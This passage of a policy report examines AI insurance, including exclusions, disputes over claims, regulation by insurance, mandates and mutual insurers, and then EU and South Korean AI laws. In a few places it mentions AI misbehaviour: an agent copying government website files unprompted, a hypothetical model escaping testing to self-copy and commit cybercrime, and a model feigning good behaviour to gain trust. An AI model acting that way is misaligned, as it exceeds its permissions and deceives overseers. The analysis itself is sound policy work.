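Some insurers do sell affirmative AI coverage. They usually add it to an existing policy, often with a low limit of its own, or sell a separate policy for losses such as false answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. The highest limits were about $50 million in July 2026. Trout and colleagues say that the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much, and that available policies are expensive and often narrow. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors over its use of pirated books cost $1.5 billion, thirty times the highest limits.

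These policies also commonly exclude accumulation risk by not covering large-scale failures at the companies that supply the models. A hospital might therefore be covered if it sets up its agent badly, but not if a defect in the underlying model disables thousands of agents on the same day. To apply the exclusion, the insurer has to show which of the two happened, which may be impossible without good technical logs.

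Small firms have fewer options. According to Trades Coverage, there was no "admitted" policy (one with state-approved wording from a state-licensed insurer) to replace the coverage contractors were losing. By contrast, separate cyber insurance was already on sale when ISO excluded cyber losses. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell pricing evidence to insurers, as saying that most companies haven't bought AI policies and that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it.

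Insurers publish few prices, partly because they negotiate each large policy separately. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, more than 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. People often don't buy what they tell surveys they would. Even if these leaders did, 10% might not be enough, since replacing independent failures with a shared one nearly doubled the premium in the worked example.

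Some UK insurers are adding wording that expressly includes AI across their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

### What insurers and customers will fight over

Insurers and their customers have had little to dispute so far. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons expects the new exclusions to cause a wave of disputes, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a similar warning about policies that still don't mention AI.

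The exclusion's scope will depend heavily on the words "arising out of". A builder might use AI to estimate the materials for a balcony and do everything else by hand. If the balcony collapses and the estimate was partly to blame, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. The definition of generative AI is also open to argument. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI camera that lets thousands of defective products through a factory's checks. Insurers worry about this sort of loss, but the exclusion might not apply, because a camera that sorts good parts from bad doesn't obviously create "content or responses".

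Harm caused by agents that act against instructions is hard to classify under liability policies, which usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended. An OpenAI agent copied files from an Australian government website without any person telling it to, and it is unclear whether an insurer should treat that as an accident, an attack or a defective product.

Lawyers will also argue about how many events the losses count as. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per event and $10 million a year, after the policyholder bears the first $50,000 of each event. An agent gives the same bad advice to 200 customers, who lose $40,000 each. The insurer pays $1 million if that counts as one event, and nothing if it counts as 200, because each loss is below $50,000. If the customers lost $100,000 each, the insurer would still pay $1 million for one event, but $10 million for 200. The insurer would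 therefore argue for 200 events in the first case and one in the second, and the policyholder would argue the opposite.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and the World Trade Center's leaseholder disagreed about whether the two aircraft strikes counted as one event or two. Billions of dollars depended on the answer. Juries decided differently for different insurers because the insurers had agreed to different wording.

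Clearer exclusions don't necessarily prevent disputes over coverage. In 2017, malware that the US government attributed to Russia's military damaged computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024.

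### Whether the exclusions are prudent

One argument for excluding AI from ordinary policies is that insurers didn't account for it when they set the prices. A bakery's premiums shouldn't have to cover the loss when a software company's coding agent deletes a database. A large enough AI loss could also leave an insurer unable to pay claims for unrelated fires and injuries. Lyons calls the exclusions "a rational response to real uncertainty". Trout and colleagues also think they are prudent, even though they want insurers to cover more AI. Exclusions also reduce moral hazard, since a business that bears its own losses has more reason to be careful.

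Businesses that lose AI cover in 2026 at least have time to look for alternatives before a disaster. By contrast, insurers had never priced terrorism before the 2001 attacks and suddenly excluded it afterwards, so airlines and builders couldn't meet the insurance conditions of their loans. This grounded flights and stopped construction projects until the government intervened.

Doyle objects that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said on the same call that much AI risk is a development of existing risks, and that no one will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. If a lorry driver follows an AI-planned route and hits a cyclist, for example, it makes little sense for cover to depend on whether AI planned the route. This is a strong objection to wording like CG 40 47, which can apply however small a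 part AI played, but a weaker one to a narrow exclusion, such as one for the failure of a model that thousands of businesses share. Marsh has an interest in broad cover, because it earns its money by arranging insurance and doesn't pay the claims.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objects for economic reasons. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) argues that insurance should accelerate AI and that government should help build a market for AI insurance. Businesses may well hesitate to use a technology if one mistake could ruin them. In one survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about possible errors, but the survey doesn't show that insurance would have changed their minds.

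The best-known estimate of the cost isn't good evidence either. AIUC calculates that the United States could lose about $200 billion of output over ten years if insurance for AI is bad rather than good. It starts with an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI will raise American output by 5.4%, or about $2 trillion. It then assumes that bad insurance would lower the country's "AI preparedness" score from 0.77 to 0.71, while good insurance would raise it to 0.79, and scales the $2 trillion in proportion. The $200 billion therefore follows from two scores that AIUC chose. Few companies seem to have been waiting for AI insurance, since business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, when over 90% of the risk was in insurance policies that didn't mention it.

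Slower adoption may also be the right result. If an agent's expected losses are greater than its benefits, the business should not use it, and a high premium makes that clear. An exclusion gives no such information. It applies equally to a company that tests its agents every week and one that has never tested them, so neither saves money on insurance by being careful. Pricing AI risk would therefore probably do more for safety than excluding it, if insurers can learn to price it.

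Exclusions might still help bring about an AI law by changing what other businesses want. A manufacturer that has to pay for its AI supplier's mistakes has more reason to want the supplier's models tested. Insurers need data on what goes wrong, and Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. Both groups would be useful allies for advocates of frontier rules, because legislators who distrust safety campaigners may listen to manufacturers and insurers. But a business that loses its cover could also ask Congress for protection from lawsuits, which would make AI companies less accountable.

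## Whether insurers can act as regulators

If insurers learn to price AI risk, they could also make developers reduce it by charging careless companies more, inspecting them and refusing to cover the worst. This is called regulation by insurance. Economists usually expect insurance to increase risk instead, because a company has less reason to prevent an accident that someone else will pay for. They call this moral hazard. Insurers can make frontier developers safer only if their supervision outweighs this effect, and developers may not buy enough insurance unless the law requires it.

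### Four premises and the doubts about them

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied that insurers rarely achieve as much as Ben-Shahar and Logue claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) draws on both papers. The case for insurers as regulators has four premises, and Abraham and Schwarcz's objections bear on each.

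| Premise | Reason to accept it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers lose money when harm occurs | Once a customer has paid the premium, every claim costs the insurer money | An insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival that spent nothing and can charge less |
| Insurers can observe care | They use questionnaires, site visits and pooled claims data | A customer can complete a checklist without becoming much safer |
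| Insurers can reward care | They can offer discounts, set conditions or refuse cover | Insurers that want more customers may charge careless ones too little |
| Policyholders respond by becoming safer | A discount tells them which precautions are worth buying | They may reduce their legal liability instead, for example by hiding information |

All four premises hold for LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. The insurer pays if the car is stolen, can check that the transmitter is installed, and often takes 20% off the premium, according to a condensed version of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. An AI developer's safety programme is much harder to check. An insurer can confirm that a company has a team monitoring its agents, but it can't easily tell whether the team would notice an agent that was hiding something.

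Abraham and Schwarcz also object to how people measure insurers' success. Suppose a company without insurance causes an average of $10 million of harm a year. Insurance makes the company careless and the harm rises to $14 million, but the insurer's inspections then reduce it to $11 million. The inspections prevent $3 million of harm a year, but the public is $1 million worse off than if the company had never bought insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz regard this as damage control. Trout accepts their point and credits insurers with a "net regulatory effect" only if harm falls below the uninsured level, here $10 million. He thinks this can happen only where something already makes uninsured companies too careless.

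### Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause

A company may be too careless because it is judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay in full for the harm it might cause. For example, a developer worth $20 billion with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm creates an expected harm of $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. A safety programme that removed the risk for $300 million would prevent $1 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $200 million, so a developer that cared only about its own finances wouldn't buy it.

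Compulsory insurance could fix this in principle. If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, and the insurer could verify the safety programme, the programme would cut the premium by at least $1 billion and easily pay for itself. Some evidence suggests that such requirements work. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. It found that small producers drilled less and did less environmental damage under the rule.

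However, nobody sells $100 billion of cover to one company. Trout puts the limit at about $20 billion, and the mandate he proposes for frontier developers starts at about $2 billion. In the example, a $2 billion policy would raise the money available to victims from $20 billion to $22 billion and leave $78 billion unpaid. A mandate of that size would therefore do little about judgment-proofness, and the case for it depends on how well the insurer supervises the developer.

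The largest developers may not be judgment-proof. In 2025, Trout thought that an unexpected $20 billion bill could bankrupt most AI start-ups, but almost certainly not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He was less sure about Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion. The four large companies had market values in the low trillions of dollars, so in principle each could pay for $100 billion of harm, and its expected payment would be the full $1 billion.

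A company can't spend its market value, though, and investors might sell its shares quickly if one of its models had just caused a disaster. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of harm and lost 80% of its value, it could pay at most $200 billion, or 4% of the damage. For companies this large, the judgment-proof argument no longer applies to harms of tens of billions of dollars, but it still applies to the worst catastrophes, which insurers can't cover either. Allen puts OpenAI's actual insurance cover at roughly $300 million, a tiny fraction of the harm in either case.

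### What insurers have inspected, and whether it worked

Supporters of private regulation most often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began in 1894 as a laboratory that tested electrical products for fire insurers and later sent inspectors to factories that used its label. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers who had to pay when buildings burned. It is hard to say how many fires UL prevented, because wiring codes, building materials and fire brigades were improving in the same decades.

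The evidence is better for cars. US car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and publishes ratings. In 2011, the institute found that drivers of cars with a good side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated poor. The ratings therefore reflected real differences in safety, although the study doesn't show how many cars manufacturers redesigned because of them.

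Nuclear insurance is the closest precedent for frontier AI, because it covers a few companies against rare and enormous accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy $60 million of private insurance, the most then available. It also promised up to $500 million of federal money on top and capped operators' liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the federal money with a charge on the industry. In 2024, each site needed $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, every operator in the country would have to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion.

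American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the compulsory private cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to an engineering score. Plants became safer after Three Mile Island, but federal regulators also tightened their rules and INPO, the industry's own inspectorate, began work, so no one can say how much of the improvement was due to the insurers.

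Cyber insurance is the usual example of insurers disappointing as regulators. Insurers sent companies long questionnaires about their security, and some later refused to cover any company without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurers had struggled to price the risk of individual companies, and that AI insurers would struggle too. Insurers with this problem use rough indicators such as a customer's size and industry, so they charge big companies more than small ones but don't reward a company for being more careful than its competitors.

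Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) take a more favourable view in *AI Governance through Markets*, saying that cyber insurers encourage better security by lowering premiums for companies with good defences and turning others away. Allen says that underwriters' demands shaped companies' security, but also that insurers never built a good way to verify it. Allen's two claims are compatible if insurers asked for precautions but seldom checked them.

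Trout defends cyber insurers' pricing by citing their loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4%, below the 40–60% that insurers generally aim for. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic, and then recovered.

This shows that cyber insurers could make a profit, but not that they made anyone safer. If attacks double and insurers double their premiums, the loss ratio stays the same while customers suffer twice the harm. Insurers may also have made it harder to learn from attacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that insurers often have lawyers run the response to a breach, and that the lawyers discourage investigators from writing down their findings because an opponent could use them in court.

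The successful insurers had two advantages that AI insurers would lack. They inspected products that changed slowly, and governments backed them. Cities wrote electrical standards into law, and federal officials could close an unsafe reactor. UL and nuclear insurance are therefore good evidence that insurers can help a regulator, but weak evidence that they can replace one.

### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

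The first step in Trout's framework for predicting when insurers will reduce harm is to look for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance. He finds few when a product harms its buyers, because customers avoid dangerous products, and more when accidents are rare, enormous and harm outsiders. His AI example is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes. The victims never chose to use the model, so the developer can't lose them as customers.

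Frontier developers have other reasons to take too little care. They are racing for market share. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can copy the results. A serious accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, so the company responsible would bear only part of the harm. Trout also suspects that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

The second question is whether insurers would correct these problems. Trout thinks that depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how much insurers compete. He compares a badly designed insurance mandate with a better one.

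| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Mostly small, frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
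| Permitted insurers | Almost any, including a subsidiary that insures only its parent | Financially strong insurers, but no such subsidiaries |
| Likely result | Insurers compete on price and wait for claims | One specialised insurer studies the risk in advance |

Without the ban on in-house insurers, Google or Microsoft could satisfy the law by moving money between its own companies, and no outsider would examine its models.

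Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. He expects the ordinary market to fail above about $500 million. At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year, which is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and 4% for one with $5 billion.

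Weil also favours compulsory insurance, mainly as an improvement on audits. A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, whereas a lenient insurer eventually has to pay for its mistakes. The prospect of losing money disciplines insurers well when claims are common, but much less well for the rare catastrophes that Trout wants them to cover. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges far too little has about an 82% chance of going 20 years without one. By then, the managers who set the price may have collected their bonuses and left.

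Trout's own history of catastrophe insurance raises another doubt. He finds that insurers are reasonably good at pricing the dangers they have thought of, but fail ruinously with those they haven't. Frontier AI could produce both kinds. He also says his model needs more empirical testing.

Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which could profit from a larger insurance market. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he says that he finished the research before joining AIUC and that the company didn't fund it.

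### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout would prefer the specialised insurer to be a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers that returns any surplus to them. If developers refused to form one, the government could force ordinary insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects that to cost developers more and produce less safety research, so the threat of it might persuade them to form a mutual.

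A mutual insurer would set standards by making them conditions of cover. Developers could ease the shortage of experts outside the companies by lending it engineers, as nuclear operators have lent staff to one another's inspections. The engineers could evaluate a member's models and recommend changes, and a member that refused would pay higher premiums or lose its cover. If insurance were mandatory, a developer without cover would be breaking the law.

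*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which Trout wrote with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani of AIUC, adds that members would review one another's incidents and jointly fund safety research. After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, engineers from several companies might work out which control had failed and require every member to fix the same weakness before renewing its policy.

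Members would have a financial reason to take these reviews seriously. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, a single $2 billion claim would use up two years of everyone's premiums, so each company would have good reason to object when another took a foolish risk. But with only five members, the mutual could hardly spread its risk, and it would need reserves or reinsurance from the start.

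Sharing information would also be harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators. Most American utilities sold electricity in separate regions, so a utility lost little by showing its methods to another. A frontier developer would be showing its models and security weaknesses to competitors. But competition doesn't rule out a mutual, since large US law firms compete fiercely and still insure one another through mutuals (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

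A mutual could also lose its influence if developers could get insurance elsewhere. America's first fire insurance mutual, which Benjamin Franklin helped to found in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them, because the trees got in firefighters' way. Three years later, some of the city's tree owners founded a rival mutual that would insure them. Trout's mandate would probably leave room for only one insurer, so developers couldn't switch to a more lenient one.

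Under ordinary negligence law, courts often judge a company's care against common practice in its industry, so a monopoly insurer covering the whole industry could reduce its claims by keeping common practice undemanding. To prevent this, Trout proposes strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. The insurer could then save money only by preventing harm or by winning disputes over who caused it.

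Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers when an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure or $1 billion in property damage. The summary lists no requirement for developers to carry insurance. Without one, a small developer could go bankrupt and leave its victims uncompensated.

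### Losses too large for any insurer

Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much. By Trout's figures, American property and liability insurers had about $1.1 trillion of spare capital in total, which must also cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Most proposals therefore add further layers of funding for losses that exceed the insurance.

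One layer could come from the other developers. Weil suggests copying the Price-Anderson Act, so that every frontier developer would owe a share if any of them caused a catastrophe. Another could come from investors who buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also push companies towards tougher safety standards. Moreira Tomei and colleagues warn that the event that triggers a payout may not match the actual loss.

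Public money would cover the top layer of losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Allen wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop now but introduce it in stages. The existing federal scheme for terrorism shares insurers' losses up to a cap of $100 billion a year.

Suppose an AI disaster costs $60 billion and the developer's insurance policy pays $2 billion. If six developers each owe up to $3 billion, they add $18 billion. The developer that caused the disaster must pay the remaining $40 billion until its money runs out, and taxpayers or the victims bear the rest.

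A government backstop can also create moral hazard. A fund that charges everyone the same rate gives no one a reason to be careful, and Trout cites the federal oil-spill fund, which relies on a fixed tax per barrel. He would rather have the government charge riskier developers more, but officials would then have to judge which developers are riskier. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, suggests that the federal government could start by making insurers price severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The estimates would be rough, but they might reveal a danger that no insurer had considered.

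No payment could compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout and Weil reply that many precautions against insurable harms would also reduce the gravest risks. Better containment of agents, for example, would help prevent both a costly breach and a permanent loss of control. This is plausible for containment and security, but less so for a model that behaves well for years to gain trust, because insurers would have no claims to learn from.

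Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, to address harms that no court could make a company pay for afterwards. If a company's conduct had created a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, a court might order it to pay $10 billion even though the disaster never happened. However, the judge or jury would have to estimate that 1%, and a company could reduce the damages it owes by hiding near misses.

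### Insurers as lobbyists

Insurers have sometimes fought for safety rules. In 1981, the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that officials hadn't justified the change. The government restored the requirement the following year, and Congress later made airbags compulsory. The federal road safety agency estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments adopt its model codes as law.

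Evidence of similar lobbying on AI is thin. Allen reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that underwriting standards can work as guardrails. Trout and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, and some of them work for insurers, but they didn't speak for their employers. Car insurers had been paying for crash injuries for decades before State Farm sued. But AI claims are still few, so most insurers have little reason yet to spend money campaigning for rules on frontier AI.

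Insurers could also help lawmakers by sharing data on losses. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists have studied insurers' old malpractice files since 1985. The anaesthetists found many deaths from breathing problems that better monitoring would have caught. New practices based on the findings helped to sharply reduce deaths. AI insurers could open their files in the same way, although their lawyers might object, as cyber insurers' lawyers have.

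Insurers might warn the public that a technology is dangerous by refusing to cover it. More than 60 property and liability insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and Allen describes the industry as "regulating by withdrawal". These exclusions are too vague a warning to support any particular law, because they don't single out the dangerous systems. A specialised insurer that refused to cover one developer's new model, and published its reasons, would give legislators much more specific evidence.

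Insurers can stop an activity by refusing to cover it if insurance is compulsory. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Frontier AI developers face no such requirement, so a company such as OpenAI can release a model without an insurer's approval.

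Insurers may also oppose rules that would help the public. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that although each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents, insurers as a group need enough risk to stay in business. They can also reduce their claims by lobbying for limits on liability. Trout takes this worry seriously but thinks people exaggerate it. He cites a study of changes to American injury law in the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence.

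So far, the clearest lobbying for AI liability limits has come from a developer. In 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect frontier developers from civil liability when people use their models to cause catastrophic harm, according to PPC Land (2026). To qualify, developers would have to meet safety and transparency requirements, which they could do by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Such a law would undermine regulation by insurance, because a developer that can't be sued for a catastrophe has no liability to insure, and so no insurer would have a reason to inspect it.

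### Insurance as a substitute for law

Politicians who dislike regulation may support insurance because it seems to make a regulator unnecessary. Ben-Shahar and Logue present insurers as a possible replacement for some government regulation, and the Cato Institute's interest in their argument shows its appeal on the right. This appeal could help a bill win Republican votes, but it could also let Congress claim to have dealt with AI while leaving the government without its own experts. Trout considers this concern warranted, but replies that private rules often work best when companies fear that the government will step in, and that insurers sometimes test a standard before lawmakers adopt it.

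Voluntary insurance would fall well short of comprehensive AI governance. An insurer can refuse to cover a company or charge it more, but it can't fine the company or order it to withdraw a model, and the company can choose to go without insurance. An insurance mandate would bind developers only if a public body punished those without cover. A bill to create the mandate would face the same veto points as any other AI bill.

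California requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's 2022 proposal on AI liability left the question to a later review, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

For frontier developers, Weil suggests amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed auditors and federal oversight. An amendment could require the largest developers to buy cover from an insurer that does the auditor's work or hires someone to do it. Developers that don't want to pay the premiums would oppose it, and so would insurers if Congress forced them to share the risk. A liability cap might win over both, as it did for nuclear power in 1957, but above the cap the developer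 would again have no financial reason to prevent further harm.

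## Broad AI laws already enacted, and what carried them

Several governments have passed broad AI laws, and none waited for insurers, a strike or a catastrophe. The laws can therefore show which forces aren't necessary, but they are much weaker evidence of which are sufficient. The European Union's AI Act is the most useful case because it is the broadest and has gone from first idea to partial retreat in about eight years.

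### A law that began with officials

The European Commission, the EU's executive, put AI on the agenda itself. In 2018 it appointed 52 experts to advise on AI. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become its president, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. She produced only a white paper in that time, but in April 2021 the Commission published a complete draft, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and putting strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or mark exams.

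The nearest thing to a triggering disaster was a scandal in the Netherlands, where tax officials, partly using a risk-scoring system, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that officials had discriminated by nationality. The report came a year after von der Leyen's promise, so the scandal may have strengthened the case for the law but didn't prompt it.

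Unions and insurers played small roles in the EU AI Act. European unions wanted a separate law on algorithms in the workplace. The Act instead requires employers to tell workers' representatives before using a high-risk system. Insurers appear in the Act mainly as companies it regulates, because it classes using AI to price life or health insurance as high-risk.

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* gives a critical explanation of why officials could do this alone. The EU's budget is only about 1% of its members' income, and "when you cannot spend at scale, you legislate". The Commission alone can propose most EU laws, and an ambitious official earns promotion by getting one passed. Washington has no equivalent of the Commission, a permanent body whose job is to draft laws and whose staff gain when the laws pass.

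### What ChatGPT changed

The 2021 draft left a gap because it regulated uses, and a general-purpose model has no single use. The Future of Life Institute and others pointed this out in August 2021, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, which was written from inside that institute. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member governments, suggested treating such models separately. The Council's text of December 2022 contained provisions on them, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. ChatGPT can hardly explain why those provisions were there, since it had come out only about a week before the Council settled the text.

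ChatGPT helps explain why the EU's rules became so much stronger. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes policymakers as caught off guard, and the deal reached on the AI Act on 9 December 2023 included separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT worked much like a focusing event, although it was a popular product rather than an accident.

Gabriele Mazzini, the draft's principal author, thinks the result was bad law. Silicon Continent reports that he blames "enormous time pressure", apocalyptic warnings, and politicians who wanted something passed before their terms ended in spring 2024. The earlier warnings are evidence against the idea that lawmakers invented the problem in a panic, but not against Mazzini's complaint about haste. He may well be right that a separate law would have suited these models better than an addition to a nearly finished one.

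### The late opposition

On 9 November 2023, a month before the deal, Germany, France and Italy turned against rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. Germany's digital minister said Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted "to play in the top AI league".

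Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, credits two start-ups, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, with the decisive influence. In 2023, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with business. American companies had lobbied far more visibly than the start-ups, but the start-ups had access to their own governments, which could plausibly hope to build national champions.

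Germany, France and Italy were one country short of being able to block the law in the Council. A blocking minority needs at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have about 47% between them.

The three governments settled for concessions. The final Act kept binding duties and fines for general-purpose models, but the heaviest duties apply only to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine these companies began a year later, which gave the governments a version of the sanction-free start they had asked for.

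### Delay in one half, enforcement in the other

The high-risk rules did not take effect on time. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had shaped the debate, called for them to be suspended. The Commission proposed a delay two months later. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The EU published the change in its official journal on 24 July, nine days before the main rules were due to start (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)).

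The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before, and the deadline for those built into products is 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of 29 June 2026, adds that machinery will no longer fall directly under the Act, and that the Commission may limit the Act where laws on products such as toys and medical devices already have similar AI requirements.

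One explanation for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that lawmakers wanted companies to have them before the duties applied. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, stresses in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act's basic approach survives. Waiting 16 months for standards is defensible, but missing standards less easily explain the machinery exemption. Legislators would also find it easier to postpone the law again, having done so once.

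The same amendment made the Act stricter in one place. After users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, produced sexualised images of real people, legislators banned AI systems that generate such images without consent. The ban began on 2 December 2026. The incident led only to this narrow ban, in an amendment that loosened much else in the Act.

The rules for general-purpose models, which the three governments had fought hardest, were not delayed. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, whereas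 California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

It is uncertain whether the office will use these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. President Trump had just threatened the EU with "a very big price" for fining Google under a different law. National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission their contact point, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

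The July breach of Hugging Face was an early test for the office. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. Campaigners were asking the Commission to move on to evaluations and fines, and pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The requests were a mild response to the breach, but American officials had no comparable law under which to demand answers.

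### South Korea's near-unanimous law

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching the president. Almost every member present voted for it. Legislators had worked on versions of the law for years and combined 19 earlier bills into it, so they had a text ready when other business was in disarray.

That summer, police and reporters had uncovered Telegram groups sharing AI-generated fake sexual images of women and schoolgirls, which caused a national scandal. Legislators responded in September with a separate criminal law. The Basic Act was meant to promote the AI industry and set some ground rules for it. It covers "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and lending, requires companies to label AI-generated content, and puts safety duties on developers of very large models. The science ministry can investigate a company and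 order it to stop or correct a violation.

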